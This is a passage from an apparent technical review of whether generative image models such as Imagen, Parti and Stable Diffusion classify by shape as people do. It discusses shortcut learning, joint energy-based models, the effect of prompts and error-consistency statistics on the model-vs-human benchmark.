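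Blur also has a much larger effect in testing than in training. Blurring the test images raised OpenCLIP's shape bias by 36 points. Blur removes a test image's fine texture, so the model cannot use it. A network trained on blurred images can still learn to use texture if it is also trained on sharp ones, as Lu and colleagues' network was later in training.

Lu and colleagues also applied the same alterations to the training images in a shuffled order, and the network ended up with a lower shape bias than when vision improved gradually.

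They then tested whether their networks could recognise shapes as well as prefer them, using pictures in which parts of a scene together form the outline of an object. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 9% of the pictures, and one trained on stylised images did so in 14%. A network trained on ImageNet photographs with the most shape-biased version of the developmental training named it in 36%. This network's high shape bias therefore reflects more than an inability to use texture.

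Lu and colleagues reached a shape bias of 90% with an ordinary discriminative network, trained on far fewer images than the generators and tested on sharp images. A shape bias that high therefore does not require a generative model, a small input or hundreds of millions of captioned images.

### Parti and Stable Diffusion

Parti's shape bias of 92% is hard to reconcile with either explanation. The model predicts image tokens and adds no diffusion noise, and its 256-pixel input is slightly larger than CLIP's. It can also use fine detail, since it performed better than Imagen on high-pass filtered images. Converting an image into tokens might remove some texture, but none of the experiments described above tested this.

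Stable Diffusion has a shape bias of 93% with 512-pixel images, so shrinking the images cannot explain its bias. Noise still could, but Stable Diffusion adds noise to a compressed code rather than to the pixels, and the argument from the falling frequency spectrum, which applies to pixels, may not hold for that code. Stable Diffusion also did better than Imagen on high-pass filtered images, so two diffusion models can differ considerably in how well they use fine detail.

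The small input therefore plausibly explains much of Imagen's score but not the other two generators' scores, and diffusion noise can explain at most two of the three. Either the generators reached similar scores for different reasons, or the scores have some other cause in common, such as training data.

### Which noise levels carry the decision

The weighting of the diffusion models' scores also counts against noise as the explanation. The weights are exp(−7t), so half of the total weight falls on noise levels below t = 0.1 and only 3% on levels above 0.5. At low noise, most of the texture is still visible. If those levels decide the label, noise cannot be hiding the texture. Shrinking the images has already removed much of the texture for Imagen, but not for Stable Diffusion.

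The label depends on the weighted differences between the errors for the various texts, so the weights alone do not determine which noise levels affect it most. When there is little noise, the model can restore the image almost equally well with any text, so the differences may be tiny. A difference at t = 0.5 affects the label more than one at t = 0.1 if it is more than about 16 times as large.

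In *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025) studied how much each noise level contributes. In one demonstration, they added noise to a picture of a parking meter and a teddy bear and had Stable Diffusion 3 restore it with a correct or an incorrect caption. At t = 0.1, the result was nearly the same with both captions. At t = 0.96, the model followed the caption but overwrote the original picture. It made changes that fitted the caption and kept the picture's structure only between about t = 0.73 and t = 0.93. This is a single example, and the same t can stand for different amounts of noise in different models.

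They also measured accuracy at each noise level, on pictures that another version of Stable Diffusion had generated. Stable Diffusion 2 classified some pictures correctly at every level, while Stable Diffusion 3 got none right at more than half of the levels. The researchers then learned new weights from 5% of the data for each task. Stable Diffusion 3 improved from 63% to 98% on a test of matching attributes to objects, and from 30% to 42% on a test of spatial relations. Versions 1.5 and 2 gained little.

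The best weights differed between models and between tasks, so no single range of noise levels matters most for all of them. *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models* (2025) uses a separate range for each class.

Jaini and colleagues used version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion, which is closer to versions 1.5 and 2 than to version 3. If version 1.4 behaves like 1.5 and 2, information about the label is available at many noise levels. This fits Clark and Jaini's earlier finding that Stable Diffusion's accuracy seems to depend less than Imagen's on the choice of weights. High noise levels could therefore influence version 1.4's answers despite their low weights. But Jeong and colleagues tested combinations of objects and attributes, not conflicts between shape and texture.

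Fathi and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about texture at high noise, because their attribute tests used only the noisiest fifth of Stable Diffusion 2's noise levels. In images of a single object, the model identified the object's shape 81% of the time but its material or texture only 37% of the time. An OpenCLIP model with the same text encoder scored 98% and 64%. Stable Diffusion 2 was further behind on texture than on shape, as one would expect if noise hides texture first. However, the two tasks may not be equally hard, and one would need to run the same test at low noise to attribute the difference to noise.

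A more direct test would be to classify the cue-conflict images at one noise level at a time. If noise causes the shape bias, Stable Diffusion should choose texture more often at low noise and shape more often at high noise. A shape bias that stayed near 93% even at the lowest useful noise levels would suggest another cause.

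## The training objective, the data and the text prompt as causes

Neither image size nor diffusion noise explains Parti's shape bias of 92%. Parti, Imagen and Stable Diffusion all learned to model whole images, using pictures with captions. Their shape bias could come from that training objective, from the captioned data, or from the text prompts that researchers use to get labels from them.

### The shortcut argument

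Suppose 95 of 100 elephant photographs show the wrinkled skin clearly, while the other five show an elephant in silhouette at sunset. A discriminative network that has learned the skin texture labels the 95 photographs correctly. The usual training loss for a photograph is −log p(correct label), which is only 0.01 once the correct label has a probability of 99%. From then on, the 95 photographs hardly change the network, and it can memorise the other five instead of learning the elephant's shape.

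Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) argue in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* that a generative classifier cannot rely on an elephant's skin texture alone, because the texture does not indicate where the trunk and legs are.

They checked part of this argument on text by training a discriminative and a generative model to recognise toxic online comments, a task in which the mention of a demographic group can serve as a shortcut. They tracked the gradient, which determines how strongly each example changes the model. In the discriminative model, the gradient soon vanished for comments that the shortcut classifies correctly, and later shrank for the others too. In the generative model, it stayed about equal for both kinds of comment and rose slightly.

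This is weaker evidence than it may seem. Li and colleagues note that a generative model can always make a single example more probable, so its gradient for that example never reaches zero. A lasting gradient means that the model is still learning something, but not necessarily the useful cue.

### Modelling a cue without relying on it

A generative model that has learned both shape and texture may still classify by texture, because much of what it has learned about images may be the same for every label.

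Li and colleagues illustrate this with a mathematical construction. Take a generative classifier and mix it with a second image model that ignores the label:

new p(x | y) = λ × p(x | y) + (1 − λ) × p_other(x)

The second term is the same for every label, so it does not change the ranking of the labels. If λ is 0.01, 99% of the mixture's generated images come from the second model, yet the mixture classifies every image as before. The images a model generates are therefore a poor guide to which cues decide its labels.

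### When a generative classifier prefers the better cue

To find out how the two kinds of classifier weight their cues, Li and colleagues analysed artificial data with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each example has three kinds of feature:

- The core feature is y plus random variation with a standard deviation of σ. With σ = 0.15, it is enough to classify practically every example.
- The spurious feature is y × B in 90% of the examples and −y × B in the other 10%. B sets how conspicuous this shortcut is.
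- The remaining features, more than a thousand of them, are pure noise.

For the generative side, they used linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class and picks the class under which the example is more probable. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If the features vary independently within each class, the weight is

weight = difference between the class averages / variance within a class

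The core feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, so its weight is 2 / 0.15² = 88.9. With B = 1, the spurious feature averages +0.8 and −0.8 and has a variance of 0.36, so its weight is 1.6 / 0.36 = 4.4. LDA relies almost entirely on the core feature because that feature varies so little within a class.

The discriminative method was logistic regression, which searches for the boundary farthest from the nearest training examples. With few examples and many noise features, it can use the shortcut to classify most examples and fit the exceptions with chance patterns in the noise.

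LDA and logistic regression were about equally accurate on examples like those in training. On the minority of examples in which the two cues disagree, LDA did about as well as on the rest, while logistic regression did much worse. LDA gave the spurious feature almost no weight after 16 training examples, but logistic regression needed thousands.

The advantage depends on the core feature. When Li and colleagues raised σ from 0.15 to 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression on both kinds of test. The table shows why, using the formula with B = 1 and unlimited training data. Its last row adds a case in which the shortcut almost never fails.

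| σ of the core feature | Spurious feature agrees with the label | Core weight | Spurious weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 90% | 88.9 | 4.4 |
| 0.6 | 90% | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| 0.6 | 99.9% | 5.6 | 499.5 |

In the last row, LDA follows the shortcut practically every time the two features disagree.

With 32 training examples, which classifier did better also depended on the noise. On both familiar and unfamiliar examples, LDA was usually better when the noise was strong, and logistic regression when it was weak. With moderate noise and a conspicuous shortcut, logistic regression did better on familiar examples and LDA on unfamiliar ones; the reverse was extremely rare.

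The analysis by Li and colleagues, who did not test shape bias, suggests that a generative classifier should prefer shape if shape varies less within a class than texture does, relative to the differences between classes. It is far from certain that ordinary photographs meet this condition. An elephant's outline changes with its pose and the camera angle, while its skin looks much the same, and almost no photograph shows a cat with elephant skin. Such data resemble the last row of the table, where the generative method relies on the shortcut. Including statues and drawings would shift the preference towards shape, so the effect of the training objective depends on the data.

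### One network, two objectives

Chang Ortega and colleagues varied the objective while keeping the architecture and the training images the same. Their study of May 2026 uses joint energy-based models (JEMs), which treat an ordinary classifier as a model of images too. For an image x, the network computes a score f(x)[y] for every label y. The relative sizes of the scores give the label probabilities, and their overall size gives the probability of the image:

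p(y | x) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Σ exp(f(x)[y′])

p(x) = Σ exp(f(x)[y′]) / Z

Both sums run over all labels, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities of all possible images add up to 1. If the scores are 3 for "cat" and 1 for "elephant", "cat" has a probability of 88%. Raising both scores by 2 keeps that probability at 88% but makes the image itself 7.4 times as probable, so one network can learn both to classify images and to model how probable they are.

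Training maximises a weighted sum:

L = α × (‖∇L_D‖ / ‖∇L_G‖) × L_G + (1 − α) × L_D

L_D, the discriminative part, is the average of log p(y | x), and L_G, the generative part, is the average of log p(x). The fraction uses the lengths of their gradients to bring the two parts to a similar scale. Without it, one part could outweigh the other by orders of magnitude. Training is purely discriminative at α = 0 and purely generative at α = 1.

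The researchers trained eleven versions on ImageNet, raising α by 0.1 each time. To save computation, they gave the networks a compressed code of each image from a fixed, pretrained autoencoder. This probably reduced accuracy only slightly, since a discriminative network they trained directly on pixels did about as well as the α = 0 version.

Shape bias rose steadily with α. The best mixed versions came close to 70%, well above ResNet-50 and AlexNet. The architecture and the images did not change, so this is good evidence that a generative objective can raise shape bias. Chang Ortega and colleagues say that these models approach the shape use of large generative models. That seems generous, because even Parti is more than 20 points higher.

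The version with α = 1 provides little evidence about generative classification, because its training never used the labels. Swapping the scores for "cat" and "elephant" would leave p(x) unchanged, so training does not tie the "cat" score to cats. Chang Ortega and colleagues call this version's shape bias unreliable, because the part of the network that assigns labels still has its random starting values.

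A generative classifier in the usual sense is nearer the middle of the scale. The probability of an image and its label together can be split in two ways:

log p(y | x) + log p(x) = log p(x | y) + log p(y)

With equal weights, the two parts of the JEM objective, log p(x) and log p(y | x), add up to log p(x | y) + log p(y). If all labels are equally common, log p(y) is constant, so maximising this sum is the same as maximising log p(x | y). Training with α = 0.5 is therefore equivalent to training a generative classifier, apart from the gradient scaling. Chang Ortega and colleagues interpret their results as favouring a balance between generative and discriminative learning, but the results also fit the view that models of p(x | y) are the most human-like.

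How a network splits this probability may matter, however. In their experiment with toxic comments, Li and colleagues also trained a model to predict the text first and then the label (p(x), then p(y | x)). They scored each model on the group of comments where it did worst. This model's accuracy was 35.4%, no better than the 35.7% of a purely discriminative model, while the same architecture reached 61.4% when it received the label first and predicted the text from it. Adding p(x) changed cue use in the JEMs but apparently not in this text model, and the two studies differ in too many ways to say why.

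### Refining the image at test time

A JEM can also alter an image to make it more probable. The energy E(x) is −log Σ exp(f(x)[y′]), so a low energy means a probable image. Each step moves the image, or here its compressed code, towards lower energy and adds a little random noise ω:

new x = x − (η / 2) × ∇E(x) + ω

The constant η sets the size of the step. Chang Ortega and colleagues applied up to 20 such steps to the cue-conflict images before classifying them. Shape bias rose in the versions with α of 0.3 or more and hardly changed at α = 0. In their example pictures, versions with a low α moved the image towards the texture class and those with a high α moved it towards the shape class.

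The generative part of the training seems to make images with a coherent shape more probable. But the refinement also weakened fine texture, and low-pass filtering raises shape bias even without a generative objective, so part of the increase may come from the loss of detail. Blurring the same images by a similar amount would show how much.

### Six comparisons with people

Chang Ortega and colleagues compared their models with people in six ways. For the gloss and uncertainty tests, they trained separate sets of models on suitable images.

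| Test | Human data | Best α | Result at that α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual similarity | Which of two distorted patches looks more like the original, and whether a distortion is visible | 0.6 | Highest score on the first task; 57.5% on the second, against 58.4% for the best discriminative model |
| Gloss | Ratings of 50 computer-generated surfaces by 20 people | 0.5 | Higher correlation with people than a generative and a discriminative model from earlier work |
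| Uncertainty | About 51 labels for each of 10,000 small photographs | 0.8 | Closest match to how people's answers were spread |
| Error consistency | Answers on the model-vs-human benchmark | About 0.5–0.6 | Higher than at either end, but lower than Imagen and Stable Diffusion |
| Cue conflict | Shape or texture answers | About 0.5–0.6 | Shape bias close to 70% |
| Informative regions | Parts of photographs that people marked as useful for recognition | 0.3 | Closest match to the marked regions |

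The study measures closeness to people on accuracy as well as shape bias, so a more shape-biased model can still count as less human-like. The cue-conflict row is therefore consistent with the finding that shape bias rises steadily with α.

Comparisons between different architectures can be misleading, as the gloss test shows. In 2021, Katherine Storrs and colleagues found that a generative network predicted human gloss ratings better than a ResNet did, and took this as support for generative learning. But among JEMs with the same architecture, the purely discriminative one did better than the purely generative one, and the one trained on both objectives did best.

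Chang Ortega and colleagues emphasise that neither end of the α scale gave the best result in any of the six tests. This alone is weak evidence that α matters, because nine of the eleven values lie between the ends. If α made no difference and the best value were random, it would lie between the ends in all six independent tests about 30% of the time ((9/11)⁶ = 0.30). A smooth rise and fall across neighbouring values is more convincing, though most of the curves are based on only two training runs per value.

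The untrained labels at α = 1 affect error consistency and uncertainty as well as the cue-conflict test, because all three depend on the model's labels. Gloss is the only test for which the researchers describe training a separate classifier on the purely generative model's features. The purely generative model was therefore very unlikely to score best on the tests that use labels.

### Captions and the wording of labels

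Captions might encourage a shape bias because the people who write them tend to name objects by shape. Someone who photographs a stone lion, for example, will probably still call it a lion. A model trained on millions of such captioned pictures would learn to name objects by shape, whatever its training objective.

Jaini and colleagues tested two CapPa models, which write captions for images and were trained on nine billion image-text pairs. Both were more shape-biased than most discriminative models but less so than the three image generators. Jaini and colleagues suggest that generative modelling may contribute to shape bias, while the objective and the data determine how strong it becomes.

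Training on captioned data could explain CapPa's score at least as well as generative modelling could. CapPa generates text, not images. It estimates the probability of a caption given an image, which is the same direction as p(y | x), and it never has to account for the whole image. The shortcut argument therefore does not apply to it directly, although predicting a full caption requires more than predicting a single label.

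Captions cannot be the whole story either, since ViT-22B and the most shape-biased network of Lu and colleagues learned from labels alone.

The text used for classification can matter as much as the training. CLIP's shape bias fell from 80% with one text per label to 57% with 80 texts. The generators lead CLIP by 12 to 19 points when every model uses one text per label, and by 35 to 42 points when CLIP uses 80 and the generators use one. Jaini and colleagues did not test the generators with 80 texts, which might lower their scores too.

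It is unclear how general this effect is. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* reports a shape bias of about 60% for CLIP, with consistent results across various prompt wordings and sets of wordings. The single "bad photo" prompt that Jaini and colleagues used may have an unusual effect. It is also unclear which version of CLIP they used, because they name ViT-L/14 in their description of the model but the smaller ViT-B in their results tables.

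### Steering with instructions

Vision-language models connect an image network, often CLIP's, to a large language model so that they can answer questions about images. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* tested models from 2023 and early 2024 on the cue-conflict images, asking them either to pick one of the 16 categories or to describe the image briefly. Their average shape bias was 61.6% when they picked a category and 63.9% when they described the image.

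Adding a language model to an image network did not consistently increase shape bias. Of eleven vision-language models, two were significantly more shape-biased than their image networks alone, two were significantly less shape-biased, and seven showed no significant difference. The size of the language model made no consistent difference either.

Instructions had a clearer effect. The researchers asked models to identify "the primary shape" or "the primary texture" in the image. They also had a language model write new instructions, using the resulting accuracy and shape bias as feedback. InternVL-Chat 1.1 had a shape bias of 68% with a neutral question, and the most effective instructions lowered it to 49% or raised it to 72%, with little change in accuracy. The search used the test images, so this range shows what is possible rather than the typical effect of a new instruction.

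Instructions moved the models further towards texture than towards shape. They could shift the models only because the image network had passed on information about both cues. Instructions had a similarly limited effect on people. When Geirhos and colleagues told human participants to ignore shape, the participants' shape bias fell only from 96% to about 70%.

Neutral rewording had much less effect. In one model, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, shape bias stayed between 59.2% and 60.2% across five versions of the multiple-choice question. These experiments do not explain the 23-point difference in CLIP, because an instruction that names a cue differs from an ordinary change of wording.

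The researchers also made images that combine the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another. When asked neutral questions, InternVL-Chat 1.1 followed the low frequencies in 34.5% of the answers that matched either photograph, and LLaVA-NeXT 7B did so in 52.4%. InternVL-Chat 1.1 was more shape-biased, yet it relied more on high frequencies. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is a reason not to treat shape bias as a preference for coarse detail.

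### What a controlled comparison would hold fixed

One could adapt the toxic-comment experiment to images by training the same autoregressive network on the same image tokens in two ways. The generative version would put the label first and train the network to predict the image from it, while the discriminative version would put the label last and train the network to predict only the label. Neither version needs diffusion noise, so noise could not explain a difference between them.

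Both versions would need to have the same number of parameters, be trained on the same images at the same size for the same number of passes, and be tested with the same label texts. Each would also need several training runs, because Ritter and colleagues found that copies of one network can differ in shape preference.

To separate the objective from the data, researchers could train both versions once on ImageNet with plain labels and once on captioned web images. The objective would be the better explanation if the generative version were far more shape-biased whichever collection it was trained on, and the data would be the better explanation if both versions had a low shape bias after training on ImageNet and a high one after training on the web images.

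An easier first step would be to run the cue-conflict test on a generator trained only on ImageNet, such as the autoregressive models of Sudakov and colleagues. Such a generator uses no captions, web images or text encoder, so a shape bias above 90% would mean that a generator needs none of them to reach the human range.

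## Whether generators make the same errors as people

Shape bias is an average over many images, so two observers can have the same score without choosing shape on the same images. Suppose each names the shape for 80 of 100 cue-conflict images and the texture for the other 20. If both name the texture for the same 20 images, they agree on all 100. If they name the texture for completely different images, they disagree on 40. Similarly, two observers can be equally accurate but make errors on different images.

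LLaVA-NeXT 7B, a vision-language model, receives its visual information from a version of CLIP. On the cue-conflict images, its shape bias is within 0.2 points of that CLIP model's, and it names one of the two cues about as often (the difference is one point). Yet *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* reports an error consistency of only 0.675 between the two, where 1 is perfect agreement, so the language model changed many individual answers while barely changing the averages.

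### Correcting for chance

In 1964 the psychologist David Green argued that a theory of perception should predict people's responses to individual stimuli, not just their average performance. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) applied this idea to comparing people with neural networks. They recorded whether each observer was right or wrong on each image, and counted how often two observers were both right or both wrong.

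This raw agreement is hard to interpret, because two accurate observers agree on most images even if their errors are unrelated. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the agreement expected by chance is

expected agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

Error consistency is the part of the remaining agreement that the observers actually achieve. The formula is Cohen's kappa, a statistic from the social sciences:

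kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers who are each right on 80 of 100 images would, by chance, both be right on 64 (0.8 × 0.8) and both be wrong on 4 (0.2 × 0.2), so their expected agreement is 68%. If they actually agree on 78%, kappa is (0.78 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.31.

| Errors of the two observers | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Agreement | Kappa |
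|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never shared | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | −0.25 |
| Unrelated | 64 | 32 | 4 | 68% | 0 |
| Partly shared | 69 | 22 | 9 | 78% | 0.31 |
| Identical | 80 | 0 | 20 | 100% | 1 |

A kappa of 0.31 therefore means that the observers share 9 of their 20 errors, where chance alone would give 4.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) give another way to interpret kappa in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. If two observers are equally accurate, and one copies the other's result (right or wrong) on some images and responds independently on the rest, kappa equals the share of results that are copied. A kappa of 0.31 therefore corresponds to copying on 31% of the images.

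One limitation of kappa for image generators is that it does not take into account which wrong answer an observer gives. If a person calls a distorted cat a dog and a model calls it an airplane, this counts as agreement because both are wrong.

Kappa also depends on accuracy, even though it corrects for chance agreement. Two observers can agree on at most 1 − |p₁ − p₂| of the images, where p₁ and p₂ are their accuracies. With accuracies of 90% and 60%, they can agree on at most 70% of the images and would agree on 58% by chance, so kappa cannexceed 0.29. If one observer makes no errors, kappa is 0 whatever errors the other makes.

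Similar errors do not prove that two observers work in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues compare such observers to two sorting programs that use different procedures but always produce the same list. They treat consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient evidence of a shared strategy.

### The benchmark and the generators' scores

The scores for image generators come from the model-vs-human benchmark, which Robert Geirhos and others published in 2021. Five of its 17 image sets are sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, stylised photographs and cue-conflict images. The other 12 contain photographs with a distortion such as noise, blur, rotation or inverted colours, mostly at several strengths. The human data come from 90 people, who completed 85,120 trials in a laboratory. In each trial, they saw an image briefly and picked one of 16 categories, as in the original cue-conflict experiment.

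Four to six people typically classified each set. For each strength of a distortion, the benchmark computes kappa between the model and each person and averages the results. It then averages over the strengths of each distortion, and then over the 17 sets, so each set counts equally, however many images it contains. The benchmark leaves out a few conditions in which people performed too badly for a useful comparison.

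Jaini and colleagues (2023) found that Imagen had an error consistency of 0.31 with people, the highest of any model they compared. CLIP with 80 texts per label and the best of three versions of ViT-22B both reached 0.28. Stable Diffusion had 0.26, Parti 0.23, and an ordinary ResNet-50 0.21.

People agree with each other more than they agree with any of these models. Chang Ortega and colleagues put agreement between people at about 0.39, citing the original benchmark paper, while *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* gives 0.43. Imagen's score is 79% of the lower figure and 72% of the higher.

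These results support a claim about Imagen more than one about generators in general. A human level of shape bias does not guarantee human-like errors, since Stable Diffusion and Parti both have a shape bias within the human range but a lower error consistency than CLIP with 80 texts, whose shape bias is only 57%. Parti is also less accurate than people on the benchmark (0.58 compared with 0.72), which limits how high its kappa can be.

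### Why ViT-22B ranks above Imagen

The benchmark also has a combined ranking for human-like behaviour, in which Imagen comes second to a version of ViT-22B. A model's score is the average of its places on three measures: the difference between its accuracy and people's, how often it and people are both right or both wrong about an image, and error consistency. The table shows the five highest-ranked models, with places derived from the published values and mean ranks. Parti is not among them.

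| Model | Accuracy difference | Raw agreement | Error consistency | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-22B, 384 pixels | 0.018 (1st) | 0.783 (1st) | 0.258 (5th) | 2.33 |
| Imagen | 0.023 (4th) | 0.761 (4th) | 0.309 (1st) | 3.00 |
| ViT-22B, 560 pixels | 0.022 (2nd) | 0.739 (9th) | 0.281 (2nd) | 4.33 |
| CLIP, 80 texts per label | 0.023 (5th) | 0.758 (5th) | 0.281 (3rd) | 4.33 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.023 (3rd) | 0.743 (8th) | 0.264 (4th) | 5.00 |

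ViT-22B leads because it is first on two of the three measures, although it is only fifth on error consistency. Raw agreement has no correction for chance, so it favours accurate models. For example, Noisy Student, a very accurate discriminative network, has slightly higher raw agreement with people than Imagen (0.764 compared with 0.761), but its error consistency is only 0.169.

Averaging ranks also discards the size of the differences. Imagen, CLIP and Stable Diffusion have the same accuracy difference to three decimal places but receive three different ranks. Imagen's lead of 0.028 on error consistency counts no more than a lead of 0.001 would. Error consistency is the better measure for the narrower question of whether a model fails on the same images as people, and Imagen leads on it.

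### How shape bias affects error consistency

Shape bias and error consistency are not independent measurements, because the benchmark uses the cue-conflict images for both. Error consistency requires a correct answer for each image, and the benchmark uses the shape class. Labelling a cat with elephant skin "elephant" therefore counts as an error, so a texture-biased network makes many errors on images that people get right.

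Geirhos and colleagues compared networks trained with different amounts of stylised photographs. Those with a higher shape bias were also more consistent with people on the cue-conflict images:

| Shape bias | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|
| 20.5% | 0.066 |
| 21.4% | 0.068 |
| 34.7% | 0.098 |
| 81.4% | 0.195 |

They conclude that networks that go by shape make more human-like errors. But some of the increase may arise because differences in accuracy limit how high kappa can be. On average, the ten people named the shape for 77.5% of these images, while the ordinary ResNet-50 did so for 18%. The two can therefore agree on at most 40.5% of the images and would agree on 32.4% by chance, so kappa cannot exceed 0.12. A network that named the shape for 70% of the images could reach a kappa of 0.81.

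By the same calculation, ResNet-50's own kappa of 0.068 is more than half of the highest value it could have reached. Geirhos and colleagues describe this kappa as little above chance, compared with 0.331 between people, and infer that people and networks probably use very different strategies. But the low kappa mostly reflects the network's clear preference for texture, which people don't share, and provides little further evidence about which shapes are difficult for it.

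This problem also affects Jaini and colleagues' comparison of every pair of observers on the cue-conflict images. The discriminative models' errors resembled each other's, while the generators were grouped with people. Since the correct answer is always the shape, observers with a high shape bias have similar accuracies, and so do those with a strong texture bias. Kappa can be high within each group but not between them. The grouping may therefore reflect shape bias as much as any finer similarity in the errors.

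The effect on the overall score is much smaller, because the cue-conflict images are only one of the 17 sets. Raising a network's kappa on them from 0.068 to 0.195 adds less than 0.01 to its overall average. Imagen leads ResNet-50 by about 0.10 overall. If the cue-conflict images alone produced that lead, Imagen's kappa on them would have to be 1.7 higher than ResNet-50's, which is impossible in practice. Imagen's lead over CLIP with 80 texts would require a difference of 0.48, which is more than the agreement between people on those images.

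Most of Imagen's lead over ResNet-50 must therefore come from other image sets. Some of these also favour models that rely on shape, since silhouettes and edge drawings contain little or no texture. But the overall score measures more than shape bias, as Parti's low result also suggests.

### How reliable the differences are

Researchers long reported error consistency as a single number with no margin of error. Klein and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by bootstrapping. They drew images at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until they had the same number, and recalculated the score. They repeated this thousands of times and used the range of the middle 95% of scores as the interval.

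In a simulation with a true kappa of 0.5 and 400 images, the confidence interval for kappa was about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the difference between people and networks in the original benchmark. It was wider for observers who were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, and images difficult enough to keep accuracy near 75%.

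Averages over all 17 sets are more stable than results from a single set. When Klein and colleagues reanalysed the benchmark's original 52 models, people were still more consistent with each other than with any model. The general order of the models was also fairly stable. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the original order and the resampled ones was 0.88, which means that about 94% of pairs of models kept their order. However, every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking.

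They found the same problem in Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by similarity to the brain and to human behaviour. A version of CLIP had the highest error consistency, but any of the other models in the top ten could have ranked second.

Klein and colleagues did not analyse Imagen, Stable Diffusion or Parti, and Jaini and colleagues give no intervals for their overall scores. Imagen's lead over ResNet-50 is large enough that it is probably real. Its lead of 0.028 over CLIP and the best ViT-22B is much less certain, and the differences between Stable Diffusion, CLIP and ViT-22B are smaller still. Because all the models classified the same images, resampling the images and recalculating the difference between two models each time would be a more sensitive test than checking whether their intervals overlap.

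Differences in accuracy also explain part of the gap between people and models. Klein and colleagues point out that people tend to have similar accuracies on a given set, while a model's can be very different, so kappa can be higher between two people than between a person and a model. In many of the benchmark's conditions, the difference in accuracy is so large that no model with that accuracy could have achieved a high score.

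### Higher accuracy and newer scores

A model can become less human-like simply by making fewer errors. For example, the most accurate of the three versions of ViT-22B has an accuracy of 0.84 and an error consistency of 0.20. The next has 0.80 and 0.26, and the least accurate has 0.64 and 0.28. The versions also differ in image size, so accuracy may not be the only reason their error consistency differs.

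*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* calculates the best possible combinations of accuracy and error consistency on the benchmark. Given the answers people gave, the highest possible error consistency is 0.674, for an observer with an accuracy of 0.67. As accuracy approaches 100%, error consistency must approach 0.

The maximum is above the human-to-human level, which is possible because an observer can agree more with each person than those people agree with each other. Suppose three people classify eight images, and each of the eight possible combinations of right and wrong answers occurs once. Any two people then agree on four images, which is exactly what chance predicts, so their kappa is 0. A fourth observer who is right when, and only when, at least two of the three are right agrees with each of them on six images, for a kappa of 0.5. The human-to-human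 level is therefore a useful reference point, but a model could exceed it without being "more human" than a person.

OpenCLIP reached 0.37 on blurred images in 2026, so Imagen no longer has the highest published score. The joint energy-based models of Chang Ortega and colleagues, also from 2026, scored below Imagen and Stable Diffusion. Both studies still use the 2023 results to represent text-to-image generators.

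### Digits and odd-one-out judgements

Other tests avoid some of these problems by changing the task. One uses controversial stimuli, images that competing models classify differently. If one model labels an image "3" and another labels it "7", at most one of them can match the human answer. Such images distinguish between models more efficiently than images on which most models agree.

Tal Golan, Prashant Raju and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte used this approach in 2020 with handwritten digits. Jaini and colleagues report that a generative model captured people's responses better than discriminative models did, and they regard this as consistent with their own result. The study predates Imagen and similar generators, so captions, huge web collections and text prompts cannot explain its result. But digits are much simpler than photographs, with little surface texture and only ten classes to learn.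 The study therefore supports generative classification in general, but it does not show that the same advantage explains Imagen's score on photographs.

A less favourable result comes from odd-one-out judgements. People see three pictures, such as a cat, a lion and a chair, and pick the one that fits least well with the others. Researchers can derive a comparable choice from a model by finding the two pictures with the most similar internal representations and treating the third as the odd one out.

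In 2024, Lorenz Linhardt, Marco Morik and others tested latent diffusion models, which, like Stable Diffusion, work on a compressed representation of the image. Chang Ortega and colleagues report that these models matched human judgements no better than standard ImageNet classifiers. They also cite a 2023 study by Lukas Muttenthaler and others, which found that the training objective and data affect agreement with human similarity judgements more than the architecture does.

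The odd-one-out test and the benchmark measure different things, so their results do not conflict. Someone may recognise a cat under heavy noise without having a view on whether cats are more like lions or dogs. A model's internal representations may also contain information that it barely uses when comparing an image with a list of labels. Still, the odd-one-out result is evidence against the general claim that generators see as people do. Stable Diffusion's shape bias is within the human range, but the model has no clear lead over the best discriminative models in error consistency. Models of its type also have no advantage over ordinary classifiers in similarity judgements.

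### The duck, the rabbit and three other illusions

Jaini and colleagues also looked at pictures that people can see in more than one way. The best known is a drawing that resembles a duck facing left or a rabbit facing right. The others are a drawing of either a young or an old woman, a painting by Giuseppe Arcimboldo in which vegetables form a portrait, and a photograph of a rock that seems to have a face.

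Jaini and colleagues gave Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Muse four ambiguous pictures, each with a text describing one possible interpretation, such as "an image of a duck" or "an image of a rabbit". They then checked whether the model's reconstruction resembled the thing described and showed it in the same place and pose as people see it. All three models passed for all four pictures. With the rabbit text, for example, the duck's bill became the rabbit's ears. The researchers conclude that the models share certain illusions with human vision.

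The demonstration shows that the models can fit two different objects to the same lines, which requires some knowledge of how the parts of each object correspond to the picture. But there are only four pictures, and the researchers judged the results by eye, without a score or a comparison with discriminative models. The text also names the object the model should find. A person can discover the rabbit without being told, and usually sees the two interpretations alternate.

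The pictures are also famous, and all four are on Wikimedia Commons. The training data may well have included copies, with captions that mention both interpretations. Each reconstruction starts from the original picture, which makes it easier to put the animal in the right place.

Muse passed the illusion test, but its reconstructions were useless for classification, even on ordinary photographs. A model that can redraw a picture as a duck therefore may not recognise a duck in the picture.

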